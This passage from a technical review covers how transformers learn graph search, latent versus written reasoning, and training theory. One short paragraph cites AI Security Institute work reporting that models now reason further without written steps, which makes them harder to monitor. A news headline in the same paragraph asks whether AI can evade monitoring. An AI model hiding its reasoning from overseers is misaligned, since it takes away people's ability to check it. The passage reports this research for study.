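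Memorisation is probably a result of the failure rather than its cause. Frydenlund's models also failed at length 4 on the unmodified task, even though they had no fixed training set to memorise.

With ten arms, the small transformer never completed even the first stage. At length 3 its skill was −0.04, an accuracy of about 6%, so it often named nodes that were not neighbours of the start. Slow learning is a better explanation for this than the one Xu and colleagues give, that the model lacks the capacity for so many branches. The larger versions did no better, and the original model handled ten arms of length 5 and 6 when it was trained to write out its steps. Following one edge in those graphs is at least as hard as finding a neighbour of the start in a smaller one. The first stage also took longer to learn as the number of arms increased.

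### Signs of a backward search

Xu and colleagues studied how the successful models find the answer by measuring where the small transformer attends when it predicts the first node. Their backtracking ratio is the share of the model's attention to the edge list that falls on the correct arm. If the model attended equally to all edges, the ratio would be 1/k.

The ratio was close to that value for every combination the model failed to learn. At length 4, for example, it was 0.34 with three arms and 0.20 with five. It was considerably higher for successful models with three or more arms. With four and five arms, the early layers attended to the target and later layers attended to edges closer and closer to the start, as expected if the model steps backwards.

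With two arms, the successful model had a ratio of 0.50, the same as for uniform attention. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may follow one arm forwards and choose the other if the first does not end at the target. That is possible, but the ratio measures only the final position's attention. Other positions could have joined edges together earlier, in which case the final position would not need to attend to each edge on the arm. The attention patterns are consistent with a backward search but do not establish that the model performs one.

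Xu and colleagues tested each fine-tuned language model on arms longer than those in its training data and sorted its wrong answers into three groups: another neighbour of the start, a later node on the correct arm, and everything else. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, trained on arms of length 3, 95% of the errors were later nodes on the correct arm. Models that had never learned to search did not make this kind of error.

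Suppose the correct arm is 12 → 40 → 17 → 33 → 22. A model that has learned to take exactly two steps back from the target answers 17, so it finds the right arm but stops too soon. This would explain why the 7-billion-parameter model did not beat guessing even one step beyond its training length. The models trained on length 5, however, were also nearly perfect at lengths 3 and 4, so they must have learned some way to detect when they had reached a neighbour of the start. On-path errors were less common in more capable models, perhaps because these models learn several strategies at once, as Xu and colleagues suggest.

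### Discovering a search and carrying it out

Models that had learned to search shorter arms could often handle longer ones on which direct training failed. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, trained on length 5, still beat guessing at length 8, while Xu and colleagues report that models trained directly on lengths 6, 7 or 8 never beat guessing. They also give 8 as the overall limit for this kind of generalisation, although in one passage they report that GPT-4o succeeded four steps beyond its training length, which would be 9.

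The paper concludes that the main difficulty is discovering the search rather than carrying it out. A model that can answer at length 8 after training on length 5 has enough layers and wide enough vectors for length 8. Yet training the same network directly at length 8 fails to find weights that work.

In a control, the model wrote the path backwards from the target to the first node, much as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments with reversed answers. Writing out the steps made the task much easier, but training still wasn't fully reliable. All the fine-tuned Qwen models learned the task within about 20 updates, even with arms of length 20. The small transformer learned most combinations of arm number and length, but it failed completely with ten arms at lengths 4 and 20 and with five arms at length 6.

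Xu and colleagues then used the written steps to teach the small transformer latent search. They first trained it to write the whole backward path, then removed the first node from the required answer, then the second, until only the answer remained. With two arms, the model ended up almost perfect at lengths 4, 5 and 6 without writing any steps. This is the clearest evidence that its failure at length 4 was not due to a lack of capacity, since the same eight layers can find the answer at length 6 if the written steps are removed gradually during training.

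The method stopped working at length 7 with two arms and at length 4 with three. Xu and colleagues again attribute this to limited capacity. But at length 7, the skill scores are the lowest possible for every number of arms, which means the model got every test graph wrong and did worse than it would have by guessing among the start's neighbours. Gradually removing steps seems to have disrupted what the model had already learned, so these failures do not show the limit of the network's capacity.

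### What remains of the Clever Hans explanation

The Clever Hans shortcut cannot have caused the failure at length 4, because the answer is a single node. The same was true when Bachmann and Nagarajan, and later Frydenlund, trained models on the first node alone. Xu and colleagues add that the same small model succeeds at length 3 with the same amount of data, so the distance to the target matters.

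This refutes only part of the original explanation. The failure at length 4 supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's other claim, that the first node is very hard to learn without supervision on the steps between it and the target. Removing the later nodes from the answer removes both the shortcut and that supervision.

Xu and colleagues' results agree with Bachmann and Nagarajan's where they overlap, although Xu and colleagues present their success at length 3 as contrary to the complete failure reported earlier. The shortest arms in the earlier experiments had length 4, and the small transformer failed at that length too.

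### Why partly correct searches earn no reward

As Bachmann and Nagarajan argued, a partly correct chain of steps does not lower the loss, so gradient descent does little to preserve the steps that are already right.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, prove how costly this can be for a related task. There are N objects and k rounds, and each round applies two permutations, which are rules that send every object to a different place. The prompt lists one of them, σ, which changes from example to example. The other, π, is hidden and stays the same, so the model has to learn it. Starting from an object x, the answer is

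f(x) = σₖ(πₖ( … σ₂(π₂(σ₁(π₁(x)))) … ))

Some everyday questions require combining facts from a prompt with background knowledge. If John plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday, a reader can work out when John plays only by knowing that quarterbacks play football.

A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the answer by doubling, but learning it from k-round examples alone is much harder. With ten objects, a learner that has half of each hidden permutation right is correct 50% of the time for a single round, compared with 10% for guessing. Errors compound across rounds, so its accuracy falls to 28% for two rounds, 13.5% for four and 10.1% for eight. With eight rounds, it takes about 50,000 examples for the advantage over guessing to match the sampling error. If the learner has only a fifth of each permutation right, its advantage after eight rounds is about two in a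 hundred million.

The proof makes this precise for any learner that relies on averages over examples, as gradient descent largely does. Such a learner works from estimates of averages, each accurate to within a tolerance. Wang, Nichani and colleagues show that learning the task requires either at least N^Ω(k) estimates or a tolerance of at most N^−Ω(k), where Ω(k) grows at least in proportion to k. Since an average over n examples is accurate to about 1/√n, either the computation or the number of examples must grow exponentially with the number of rounds. In principle, about kN log N examples contain enough information to learn the task.

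### What easier examples contribute

The same group proves that the number of examples needed no longer grows exponentially with k when the training data mix easy and hard problems, with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k rounds. The number is still large, growing in proportion to k⁴N⁶ apart from logarithmic factors.

This guarantee holds whether training starts with the easy problems or mixes all the problems together. Even with mixed data, the model learns the easier problems first. At the start, only the first layer gets a useful gradient, which comes from the one-round problems. The later layers attend equally to everything, so the signals cancel. Once the first layer has learned a single round, the second can combine two of its results to solve two-round problems, and then the third can combine two of those.

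The proof relies on a setup that makes learning considerably easier. The value matrices are fixed in advance, and each difficulty level has its own output layer, which reads from the network layer that should solve it. But an ordinary encoder transformer without these aids showed the same effect. It learned four-round problems when trained on 100,000 examples with a mix of one, two and four rounds, but failed when trained only on four-round problems.

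*The Power of Power Law* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler task, simple enough to calculate the strength of the signal. Each of d skills has a hidden value of +1 or −1. An example names k skills, and the answer is the product of their values, so a single wrong value reverses it. The model has one weight wⱼ for each skill and has to learn the correct value wⱼ*.

If the weights start out small, the first gradient step pushes wⱼ towards its correct value with a strength of roughly

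k · pⱼ · |A|^(k−1), where A = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ wᵢ*

Here pⱼ is the frequency of skill j, and A measures how well the current weights agree with the correct ones. (If A is negative and k is even, the model learns all the signs reversed, which gives the same products.) With 100 equally common skills and random initial weights of typical size 0.1, A has a typical size of 0.01, so each additional step in the problem makes the signal roughly 100 times smaller.

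The table gives the initial push for different numbers of steps. In the last two columns, skill frequencies follow a power law, so a few skills are very common and most are rare. The frequency of the skill with rank j is proportional to 1/j^1.5.

| Steps per problem | Equally common skills | Power law, commonest skill | Power law, rarest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.00041 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.038 | 0.000038 |
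| 3 | 0.000003 | 0.0026 | 0.0000026 |
| 4 | 0.00000004 | 0.00016 | 0.00000016 |

When the skills are equally common, a one-step example gives a push 250,000 times as strong as a four-step example. The one-step examples also strengthen the push from the four-step examples, which rises from 0.00000004 to about 0.005 once the one-step examples have brought every weight halfway to its correct value (A = 0.5).

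### A single depth can be enough if the data are uneven

The power-law columns suggest that making some skills more common than others can also strengthen the signal, without shortening the problems. With four steps, even the rarest skill gets an initial push about four times as strong as it would if all skills were equally common, because the push depends on A and the common skills make A much larger.

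Wang, Dang and colleagues trained a model to combine permutations of five objects, of which there are 120. Given a sequence of four permutations, the model had to output their combined effect without writing intermediate steps. It failed when all permutations were equally common in training. When their frequencies followed a power law, the model learned the task almost perfectly, even though the test still used all permutations equally often.

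Every training example had the same number of steps, but some were easier than others. At these frequencies, the most common permutation fills the first three positions in about 7% of examples. The model can then treat those three as a fixed opening and learn what the fourth permutation does. If all permutations were equally frequent, a given permutation would fill the first three positions about once in 1.7 million examples.

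The training curves fit this account. The model first learned problems made of common permutations. After that, examples with one rare permutation produced a larger gradient when the other three were common. Learning was faster when the most common permutation was the one that leaves everything in place, because many four-step problems then effectively had fewer steps. But the power law also helped when the frequency ranking was random or reversed.

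The theorems do not fully cover this result. When all skills are equally common, learning a k-step product task takes at least about d^(k/2) examples or a comparable amount of computation. When skill frequencies follow a power law with exponent α, about d^(2α) examples are enough for any number of steps. For d = 100 and α = 1.5, that is a million examples, compared with a minimum of about 10,000 for four steps and 100 million for eight when skills are equally common. At these values, the theorems therefore show an advantage for the power law only above six steps, but the permutation experiment used four.

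### Does mixed depth explain the deeper searches?

Saparov and colleagues' small transformers searched much further than the models Xu and colleagues studied. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to mixed depths in the training data. Training on many different lookaheads, rather than just one, lets a model learn a short search first and then extend it. The theory of composed functions supports this explanation, as do Frydenlund's results with mixed arm lengths and those of Abbe and colleagues with mixed cycle sizes.

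However, the comparison with Saparov and colleagues is not controlled. Their models had no causal mask and were trained on thousands of times as many different graphs as Xu and colleagues' small transformer. Either difference could explain part of the gap. A direct test would keep the model and the amount of data the same and only add shorter arms.

Remedies other than mixed depth also work. The permutation experiment succeeded with a single depth, and Frydenlund's models learned arms of length 4 when the edges nearer the start came first in the list. The explanation is more convincing if it is broadened to say that training needs some examples in which a partly correct computation already lowers the loss. Shorter problems provide such examples, and uneven frequencies or a more convenient order of edges can too. Xu and colleagues name the nodes at random and shuffle the edges, which removes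 most such irregularities.

Training on problems of mixed depth does not always remove the need for more data on longer problems, either. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained models from scratch to answer questions that chain two, three or four facts, without writing out the steps. The data needed grew exponentially with the number of facts. Starting with easier questions reduced the amount but did not eliminate the problem. Wang, Dang and colleagues found that making some relations much more common than others sped up learning on the same kind of task.

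The lower bounds do not apply directly to star graphs, because they concern a learner that has to identify one hidden function among very many. The star-graph task has no hidden function, since the prompt contains every edge and the correct procedure is always the same. Abbe and colleagues make this point about their cycle task and propose a different measure, the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with each token's count, gives a learner useful information about the answer.

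A single edge at the start node is enough to identify a neighbour, which fits the quick success of the first training stage. Choosing the correct neighbour requires combining more edges. If the correct arm is 12 → 40 → 17 → 33 → 22, the model has to combine the three edges from 40 to 22, while an arm of length 3 requires combining only two. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that transformers can efficiently begin to learn a task exactly when this number stays constant as the input grows. It stays constant at any fixed arm length, so the conjecture does not predict an absolute barrier at length 4.

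More likely, the resources needed for discovery rise steeply with each additional edge. That would be consistent with the small gains from much larger models, because even a great increase in resources would add only another step or two. The limit that Xu and colleagues measured would then depend on the training budget and the data.

### Newer models and written reasoning

GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and later models can do considerably more without writing out their steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on mathematics problems with no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. These times cannot be converted into arm lengths, because a hard mathematics problem may not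 involve a long chain of dependent steps, but they are a reason not to assume that 7 is the limit for current models.

Xu and colleagues infer that models may have to write down complex reasoning, which would help people monitor it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) suggests that monitoring is instead getting harder. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

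## Learning to search by writing out the steps

When the training text contains the steps of a search, a model doesn't have to find the whole route before it writes the first node. Each step can be a simple lookup, and the loss provides a training signal for each one. This would explain why the Qwen models that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned learned so quickly to write 20-edge arms backwards. Two theoretical papers prove that gradient training can find suitable weights, one for paths in trees and the other for depth-first search in directed graphs.

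### From a leaf to the root of a tree

In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) study trees with a single root. Every other node has exactly one incoming edge, from its parent, and a node without children is a leaf. The model receives the edges in random order, together with the root and a goal, which is always a leaf.

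In the easier of their two tasks, the model writes the path from the goal to the root. Suppose the edges are 12 → 40, 12 → 5, 40 → 17 and 40 → 9, and the goal is 17. The model finds the edge that ends at 17 and writes 40, then finds the edge that ends at 40 and writes 12. One layer with one attention head is enough, because each edge enters the network as a single vector with the parent in one half and the child in the other. The head compares the current node with the child half of every edge. It works if the comparison gives a score of

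α if the two nodes are the same, and about 0 otherwise

As α grows, the softmax puts nearly all the attention on the one edge that ends at the current node.

Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent produces this pattern. They train only the matrix that compares nodes, starting from zero, on perfect binary trees of depth m. The scores for equal nodes keep growing while the rest stay small. Reducing the training loss to ε takes a number of training steps roughly proportional to mS/ε, where S is the number of available node names. Teacher forcing supplies the earlier steps of the search, but the loss is the squared distance between the output vector and the correct one, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the usual next-token loss.

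The learned rule also works on trees that were not in the training data, including irregular trees and trees with longer paths. Let N be the number of nodes in a training tree. Once training has run long enough, a test tree with n nodes and a path of ℓ edges has a loss of at most

4 · max(1, ((n + ℓ − 1)/(N + m − 2))²) · (ℓ/m) · ε

In this test, the model continues from its own output. If the training trees have 31 nodes and a depth of 4, the bound for a single chain of 31 nodes is about 99ε, even though its path is more than seven times as long as any in training. The node names must still come from the set used in training, because the model has no trained weights for other names.

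### Two heads for the forward path

In the harder task, the model must write the path from the root to the goal. At 12, it would have to choose between 40 and 5, as it would at the start of a star graph. Yang and colleagues avoid this choice by having the model write the path backwards and then reverse it.

A single layer now needs to track which half of the task it is in. Each edge in the prompt therefore carries a marker, "backward" or "forward", and the model writes a marker with every step. One attention head finds the next node on the path, and another chooses the marker.

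In the backward stage, the path head gives higher scores to the edges in the prompt, where it finds the parent of the current node. In the forward stage, it gives higher scores to the steps that the model has already written. The prompt has two edges leaving 12, but only one of them leads to a node on the written path, 40, so the head no longer has to choose. The other head repeats "backward" until the current node matches a special entry for the root in the prompt. It then copies that entry's marker, "forward".

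Gradient descent learns these attention patterns from weights that all start at zero. Early in training, the path head's preference in the backward stage moves the wrong way, towards steps already written, before it reverses. Yang and colleagues fix the value matrices so that one head can pass on only nodes and the other only markers, while training determines where each head attends. The division between the heads is therefore partly built in, although they describe the heads as specialising on their own.

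The guarantee for unseen trees applies to this task too. Yang and colleagues also tested both models on 1,024 random trees whose nodes had up to three children, and the test loss approached zero along with the training loss.

### What a tree leaves out

Neither task requires the model to recover from a wrong turn. Each node has only one parent, so the walk from the goal to the root has no choices or dead ends. Bachmann and Nagarajan's reversed answers made star graphs easy for the same reason. Deeper transformers can carry out such a backward walk without writing it down.

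In a general directed graph, several edges can enter the same node, and following one of them backwards may lead away from the start. Going forwards, the model may enter a branch that never reaches the target, or follow a cycle back to an earlier node. It needs a record of the nodes it has visited and a way to return from dead ends.

### Depth-first search as text

Ma and Sojoudi (2026) study this harder problem in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* and provide computer-checked proofs of their theorems. Their model learns depth-first search. From the current node, the search moves to any child it has not visited. If there is none, it goes back to the parent, which here means the node from which it first reached the current one. The search ends when it reaches the target or has tried everything reachable from the start.

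In a graph with the edges 4 → 1, 1 → 2, 1 → 5, 2 → 4 and 5 → 7, one valid trace of a search from 4 to 7 is 4 1 2 1 5 7. The only edge from 2 leads back to 4, so the search returns to 1 and tries 5.

When the search first visits node 1, moving to either 2 or 5 is valid. The model doesn't have to determine in advance that 2 leads nowhere, so it doesn't need the lookahead that makes star graphs hard. But the output is longer, with up to 2N − 2 moves in a graph of N nodes.

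### One layer or two

Ma and Sojoudi prove that a one-layer transformer can perform this search on every graph only if it is very large. In their prompts, the two ends of an edge are separate tokens, whereas Yang and colleagues put them into one vector. The proof uses a small part of the search: given M edges and a node with exactly one outgoing edge, find where that edge leads. A one-layer model that always succeeds needs

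heads × width × precision ≥ constant × M

Width is the length of the vectors, and precision is the number of bits used to store each number. Since a graph of N nodes can have on the order of N² edges, the required size grows with N².

The proof turns the task into a communication problem between two people. Alice has M secret bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. They construct a graph of M edges in which Alice's bits determine where the edges end and Bob's choice determines which edge starts at the node in question. In a single layer, each head adds up contributions from all positions, so Alice can calculate her own tokens' contribution without knowing Bob's choice and send it to him. Bob adds the rest, finishes the calculation and learns his bit. Because Alice does not know which bit he wants, her message must contain about M bits of information. The number of heads, the width and the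 precision limit the message's length, which gives the bound.

With two layers, the first layer can copy the start node of each edge to the token for its end node, which makes the lookup easy. Ma and Sojoudi construct a two-layer network that performs the entire search with a fixed number of heads, vectors of length 4N + 3 and about log N bits per number. The network's size by the same measure grows only as N log N.

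This difference concerns how much information one layer can bring to one position. Ma and Sojoudi claim no advantage in running time or number of weights. The difference also depends on the graph having many edges. If the number of edges grows only in proportion to N, so does the lower bound, and the theorem no longer shows that a second layer helps.

### How visited nodes cancel

The second layer has a forward head and a backtracking head. The forward head adds points for every node that the current node has an edge to and subtracts points for every earlier appearance in the trace:

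forward score of v = c₁ · (edges from the current node to v − appearances of v in the trace)

The backtracking head compares the steps that arrived at the current node with those that left it:

backtracking score of v = c₂ · (steps from v to the current node − steps from the current node to v)

The network replaces negative scores with zero and adds the two results. The constant c₁ is larger than c₂, so an unvisited child scores higher than the parent. The example below uses c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1.

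| Trace so far | Nodes with a positive score | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | node 1: 2 | 1 |
| 4 1 | node 2: 2, node 5: 2, node 4: 1 | 2 (tied with 5) |
| 4 1 2 | node 1: 1 | back to 1 |
| 4 1 2 1 | node 5: 2, node 4: 1 | 5 |
| 4 1 2 1 5 | node 7: 2, node 1: 1 | 7 |

In the third row, node 4 is a child of the current node, but it has already appeared once, so its forward score is 2 − 2 = 0. This keeps the search from going round the cycle. In the fourth row, node 2 scores 0 in both heads. Its forward score is again 2 − 2, and its backtracking score is 1 − 1 because the search went from 1 to 2 and came back. Node 4 keeps its backtracking point because the search arrived from there and has not returned.

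The target does not affect any of these scores. It only tells the search when to stop.

Additional layers could make the search less wasteful. Ma and Sojoudi construct networks with k layers, for any k from 3 upwards, that first check whether an unvisited child leads to the target within a certain distance. The total lookahead is

1 + 2^(k − 3)

edges, which is 2 for three layers, 9 for six and 33 for eight. A three-layer network would go directly from 1 to 5 in the example, since 5 is one edge from the target. The check does not compare distances, however, so the network may still choose a longer route when two children are both within range. The construction also requires attention without a causal mask, and the theorem about training does not cover it.

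### What training has to find

The training theorem concerns the two-layer network. Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer, which copies information from the preceding token, and the second layer's value and output matrices. They train the four N × N matrices that decide where the two heads attend:

- A₁, in the forward head, compares the current node with the nodes in the trace.
- A₂, in the forward head, compares it with the node where each edge begins.
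- B₁, in the backtracking head, compares it with the node at which each step arrived.
- B₂, in the backtracking head, compares it with the node that each step left.

Much of the algorithm is therefore present before training. For example, the fixed matrices already make the forward head add the ends of edges and subtract nodes from the trace. But the heads do not yet attend strongly to the right positions.

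All training examples use the same graph with different node numbers. A chain of three edges leads from the start to a hub, and K edges lead from the hub to its children. With seven nodes and two children, the edges could be 6 → 5, 5 → 4, 4 → 1, 1 → 2 and 1 → 3, with 7 as an unreachable target. The loss covers the part of the search that begins at 4 and continues 1 2 1 3 1 4. It is the ordinary next-token cross-entropy with teacher forcing, averaged over every possible numbering of the nodes.

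This loss cannot reach zero, because the trace visits the children in one particular order, while the model gives all unvisited children the same score. With eight children, a loss of log(8!), or about 10.6, remains even if the search is perfect. Ma and Sojoudi therefore measure success with a different loss, which counts any valid move as correct.

Averaging over all numberings makes the mathematics much simpler. As in Ye and colleagues' theory, a matrix that treats all nodes alike has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. If the four matrices start in this form, gradient flow keeps them in it. For 16 nodes, this reduces 1,024 weights to eight numbers, and four quantities calculated from them determine how the search develops:

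- a₂ is the number of points the forward head gives to each child of the current node.
- b₁ is the number it subtracts for each appearance in the trace.
- g₁ − d₁ is the number the backtracking head gives for a step that arrived from a node.
- g₂ − d₂ is the number it subtracts for a step that left for that node.

### Why the forward score grows twice as fast

Ma and Sojoudi prove that a₂ and b₁ grow like 2 log t, where t is the training time multiplied by the learning rate, while g₁ − d₁ and g₂ − d₂ grow like log t. The softmax takes the exponential of each score. Apart from constant factors, the probabilities are therefore in the ratio

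unvisited child : parent : other nodes = t² : t : 1

An unvisited child, if there is one, outweighs the parent by a factor that grows with t. Otherwise, the parent outweighs all the other nodes by a similar factor. Visited children are among these other nodes because a₂ and b₁ grow at the same rate and nearly cancel.

The difference in growth comes from what each score has to compete with. Let X be the score of an unvisited child and Y the score of the parent. When the correct move is to go back, the competing scores stay bounded, so the remaining error is proportional to e^(−Y). When the correct move is forward, the strongest competitor is the parent, and the error is proportional to e^(Y − X). Under cross-entropy loss, the scores grow roughly in proportion to these errors:

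dY/dt ≈ b · e^(−Y)

dX/dt ≈ a · e^(Y − X)

The first equation implies that e^Y grows in proportion to t. Substituting this into the second equation makes the growth rate of e^X proportional to t, so e^X grows like t². The full equation for Y has another term because forward steps lower the parent's score, but this term changes only the constants.

The resulting guarantee is that the probability of an invalid move approaches zero at every point in a valid search on any directed graph with N nodes, even though the only training graph is a tree. This works because the weights store a way of matching nodes that does not depend on the graph's shape. The guarantee does not extend to graphs with more nodes, since each matrix has one row per node.

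### The test on random graphs

To test the theory, Ma and Sojoudi trained the four full matrices on graphs of 16 nodes in which the hub had eight children. Training ran for ten million steps, with 128 random numberings per step. They also solved the equations for the eight numbers over a much longer period. In both cases, the growth rates were within 2% of the predicted values of 2 and 1.

They then measured the error on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs, which could contain cycles.

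| Correct move | Number of states | Error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| to an unvisited child | 39,715 | proportional to 1/t |
| back to a parent other than the start | 20,388 | proportional to 1/t |
| back to the start | 4,222 | proportional to 1/t^0.9375 |

The model chose a valid move in most kinds of state from about t = 40 (800 training steps at the learning rate used). The last errors disappeared only around t = 20,000 (400,000 steps). They occurred when the current node had both an unvisited child and an edge back to its parent. In that case, the parent receives points from both heads, because a₂ is slightly larger than b₁ and the forward head does not cancel it completely.

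Returning to the start improves more slowly because the training trace never includes this move, and the other steps lower the start node's score by (1/N) log t as a side effect. This reduces the exponent from 1 to (N − 1)/N, or 15/16 for 16 nodes. The difference is small in practice, since t^(1/16) is only about 3.7 even at t = 10⁹. Throughout the period that Ma and Sojoudi studied, the states with edges back to the parent had the largest errors.

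### A starting point without backtracking

The theorem requires all the initial weights to be very small, at most on the order of 1/N², and the diagonal entries of A₂ and B₁ to be slightly larger than the rest. The heads therefore begin with a weak tendency to match equal nodes.

If every entry has the same value instead, g₁ − d₁ is zero, and so is the parent's backtracking score. The ReLU function has no well-defined slope at zero, so training depends on which slope the software uses there. If it uses zero, no gradient reaches the backtracking head, which then never becomes active in exact arithmetic, so the model could learn to go forwards but not to return from a dead end.

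This weakness affects only one special starting point, because the theorem holds given any small difference in the right direction. The experiments also suggest some tolerance for noise. With only 128 numberings per step, the backtracking matrices moved far from the symmetric form early in training but later returned to it. But the theorem does not cover the random initial weights of ordinary transformers, or training in which the first layer is also learned.

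### Traces on larger graphs

Saparov and colleagues trained every layer of their transformers on depth-first traces, with less encouraging results. The model received a graph and the nodes visited so far, and had to predict the next node. In the test, they counted any valid next node as correct, as in Ma and Sojoudi's second loss.

These traces, from experiments on graphs without cycles, list each node only once, so a return from a dead end is a single jump. For example, the trace 4 1 2 1 5 7 would become 4 1 2 5 7. After 2, the model has to find an earlier node with an unvisited child and output that child in one step. If the trace included the return, the model would only have to output 2's parent at that step.

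A three-layer model learned the task for every graph size that Saparov and colleagues tried, whereas latent search needs more layers as the paths get longer. Learning still became harder as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger models learned from fewer examples but needed far more computation overall, so increasing the model's size did not make the task easier.

Backtracking over long distances was a separate problem, which a simple change to the training data largely solved. Saparov and colleagues inserted random amounts of blank padding between the nodes in the trace, so the same node could appear at many different positions. A seven-layer model trained this way backtracked over longer distances much more reliably. But the padding did not help with larger graphs. The experiments on graph size already included every backtracking distance equally often, so a shortage of long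 backtracks cannot explain why larger graphs were harder.

They also tried selection-inference, which divides each step of the search in two. The model first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited child, then names one of that node's unvisited children. The training data varied both the number of nodes to select from and the number of children. A four-layer model again had more trouble with larger graphs, and making the model bigger did not help on graphs of up to 45 nodes.

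Ma and Sojoudi's theorem is compatible with these difficulties. It guarantees that training eventually succeeds, but its constants depend on the number of nodes in a way it does not specify. They trained the full matrices only on 16-node graphs. They solved the reduced equations for up to 32 nodes, but this tested how fast errors decline, not how much training the whole network needs. Their more detailed traces may also make the task easier. Neither group compared the two formats in the same model, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the trace and how much from the fixed layers.

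### Steps that hold several branches

A written trace follows one branch at a time. Zhu and colleagues instead use vectors that can hold several branches as intermediate steps, so the model can extend them all together without backtracking. Ma and Sojoudi present the two results as complementary, since both show that a two-layer transformer can learn to search a directed graph through intermediate steps.

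The training signals differ, however. A depth-first trace gives the model a token to predict at every step. A vector that stands for several nodes is not a token in the training text, so it cannot serve as an ordinary next-token label. The result of Zhu and colleagues is therefore evidence that intermediate steps are useful, but not that predicting written text teaches a model to search.

### Rewarding only the final answer

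Someone has to produce search traces before a model can learn from them. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can discover useful steps without seeing any. They use reinforcement learning. The model generates its own steps and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and training makes the choices that led to a reward more likely.

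The graph consists of two separate chains of n nodes. Given a starting node, the model has to name the last node of the same chain. The chains don't branch, so the model has to follow edges but not search among alternatives. As with reachability in general, a model with a fixed number of layers presumably can't give the answer in one step for chains of every length, but a one-layer model can find it by writing out one node after another.

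A model that wandered back and forth along the correct chain would still receive the reward if it eventually reached the right end. Ran-Milo and colleagues nevertheless prove that training produces a model that moves forwards at every step with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Training time grows in proportion to n² if a fixed share of the training examples start close to the end of a chain. Under that condition, the model also succeeds from starting points farther from the end than any in training.

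Without such easy examples, the model hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with n. Suppose an untrained model has a 10% chance at each step of jumping to a distant node. It completes three steps without a jump 73% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 0.003% of the time. After a jump, the model is equally likely to end up at either chain's last node. Nearly all long attempts therefore have a 50% chance of earning a reward, so the rewards contain almost no information about which steps were good.

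The proof simplifies the model considerably. Each edge is a single token, the attention is linear, and only the attention matrix changes during training. The model must also start with a slight preference for moving forwards, which stands in for what a language model might have learned in pretraining. The theorem about successful training also assumes that all examples are either very easy or fairly hard, although training also worked in experiments with examples in between.

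Ran-Milo and colleagues tested how easy examples affect learning on systems of arithmetic equations, where a variable can depend on several others. One experiment started from Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, and another from a model pretrained on worked solutions to simpler versions of the task. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the hardest problems (difficulty 15 for Qwen and 20 for the other model).

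| Training problems | Qwen 2.5 | Model pretrained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Only the hardest | 52.9 | 43.2 |
| All difficulties, including the hardest | 96.2 | 84.8 |
| Only easier ones (up to 10 for Qwen, 17 for the other) | 91.6 | 78.7 |

Both models did far better when training included easy problems, even if it left out the hardest ones. Easy problems still helped in a further comparison that kept the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training the same, so variety alone does not explain the benefit. But models that trained only on very easy problems did not learn to solve the hardest ones.

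## Graphs stored in the weights

In most of the experiments so far, each prompt contained a new graph, so the model needed a procedure that works on any graph. A model can also memorise one fixed graph during training and then answer questions about it. Two groups trained transformers this way with next-token prediction and reached nearly opposite conclusions. One found that models fail to join routes that appear in separate training paths, while the other found that they can find paths through star graphs with 10,000 arms.

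### The same graph in the prompt and in the weights

In the star graph from the earlier examples, the path to the target 22 is 12 → 40 → 17 → 22. When the graph is in the prompt, the node numbers change from one prompt to the next, so in the next prompt node 40 might be at the end of an arm or missing.

If the graph is stored in the weights, node 40 always comes between 12 and 17. The training data contain a short sequence for each edge, such as "40 17" or "17 22", and complete paths to some of the targets, such as 8 and 9, the ends of the other two arms. In the test, the model gets the target 22 without any edges and has to produce "12 40 17 22", a complete path that was not in the training data.

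The vector for node 40 can therefore hold information about where 40 lies in the graph, which would be useless if the node numbers changed with every prompt. The model can also learn this information over thousands of updates, whereas a model given a new graph in its prompt has to compute it all in its forward pass.

### Path-finding with two tables

*ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trains transformers on paths from one directed graph. Each training sequence gives the start, the target, then a path between them, so the path above would be written 12 22 12 40 17 22. In the test, the model gets only the start and the target, and any valid path counts as correct.

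They prove that for any such graph, a transformer with one layer and one attention head can do this. Its weights contain two tables. The entry edge(i, k) is 1 if an edge leads from i to k, and reach(j, k) is 1 if the graph has a path from k to j. At every step, the attention head looks only at the target j and retrieves its row of the reach table, while the MLP retrieves the current node's row of the edge table. If the current node is i, each candidate k gets the score

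score(k) = c · edge(i, k) + c · reach(j, k)

A neighbour that leads to the target scores 2c, and every other node scores about c or less. If c is large, nearly all the probability goes to valid next nodes.

This network does not search, because the reach table already contains the answer for every pair of nodes. Its vectors need two more entries than the graph has nodes. Whether training can produce such a network depends on how training fills in the reach table when the training paths cover only some pairs.

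### Which entries training fills in

To analyse this, Wang, Shen and colleagues fix the attention on the target, reduce the MLP to a single matrix, and give each node a vector with a 1 in its own slot and zeros elsewhere. The model then learns only the two tables, and the probability p(k | i, j) of moving from i to k on the way to j is proportional to exp(edge(i, k) + reach(j, k)).

Let N(i, j, k) be the number of times the training paths to j go from i to k, and N(i, j) the total over all k. The loss then changes with an entry of the reach table at the rate

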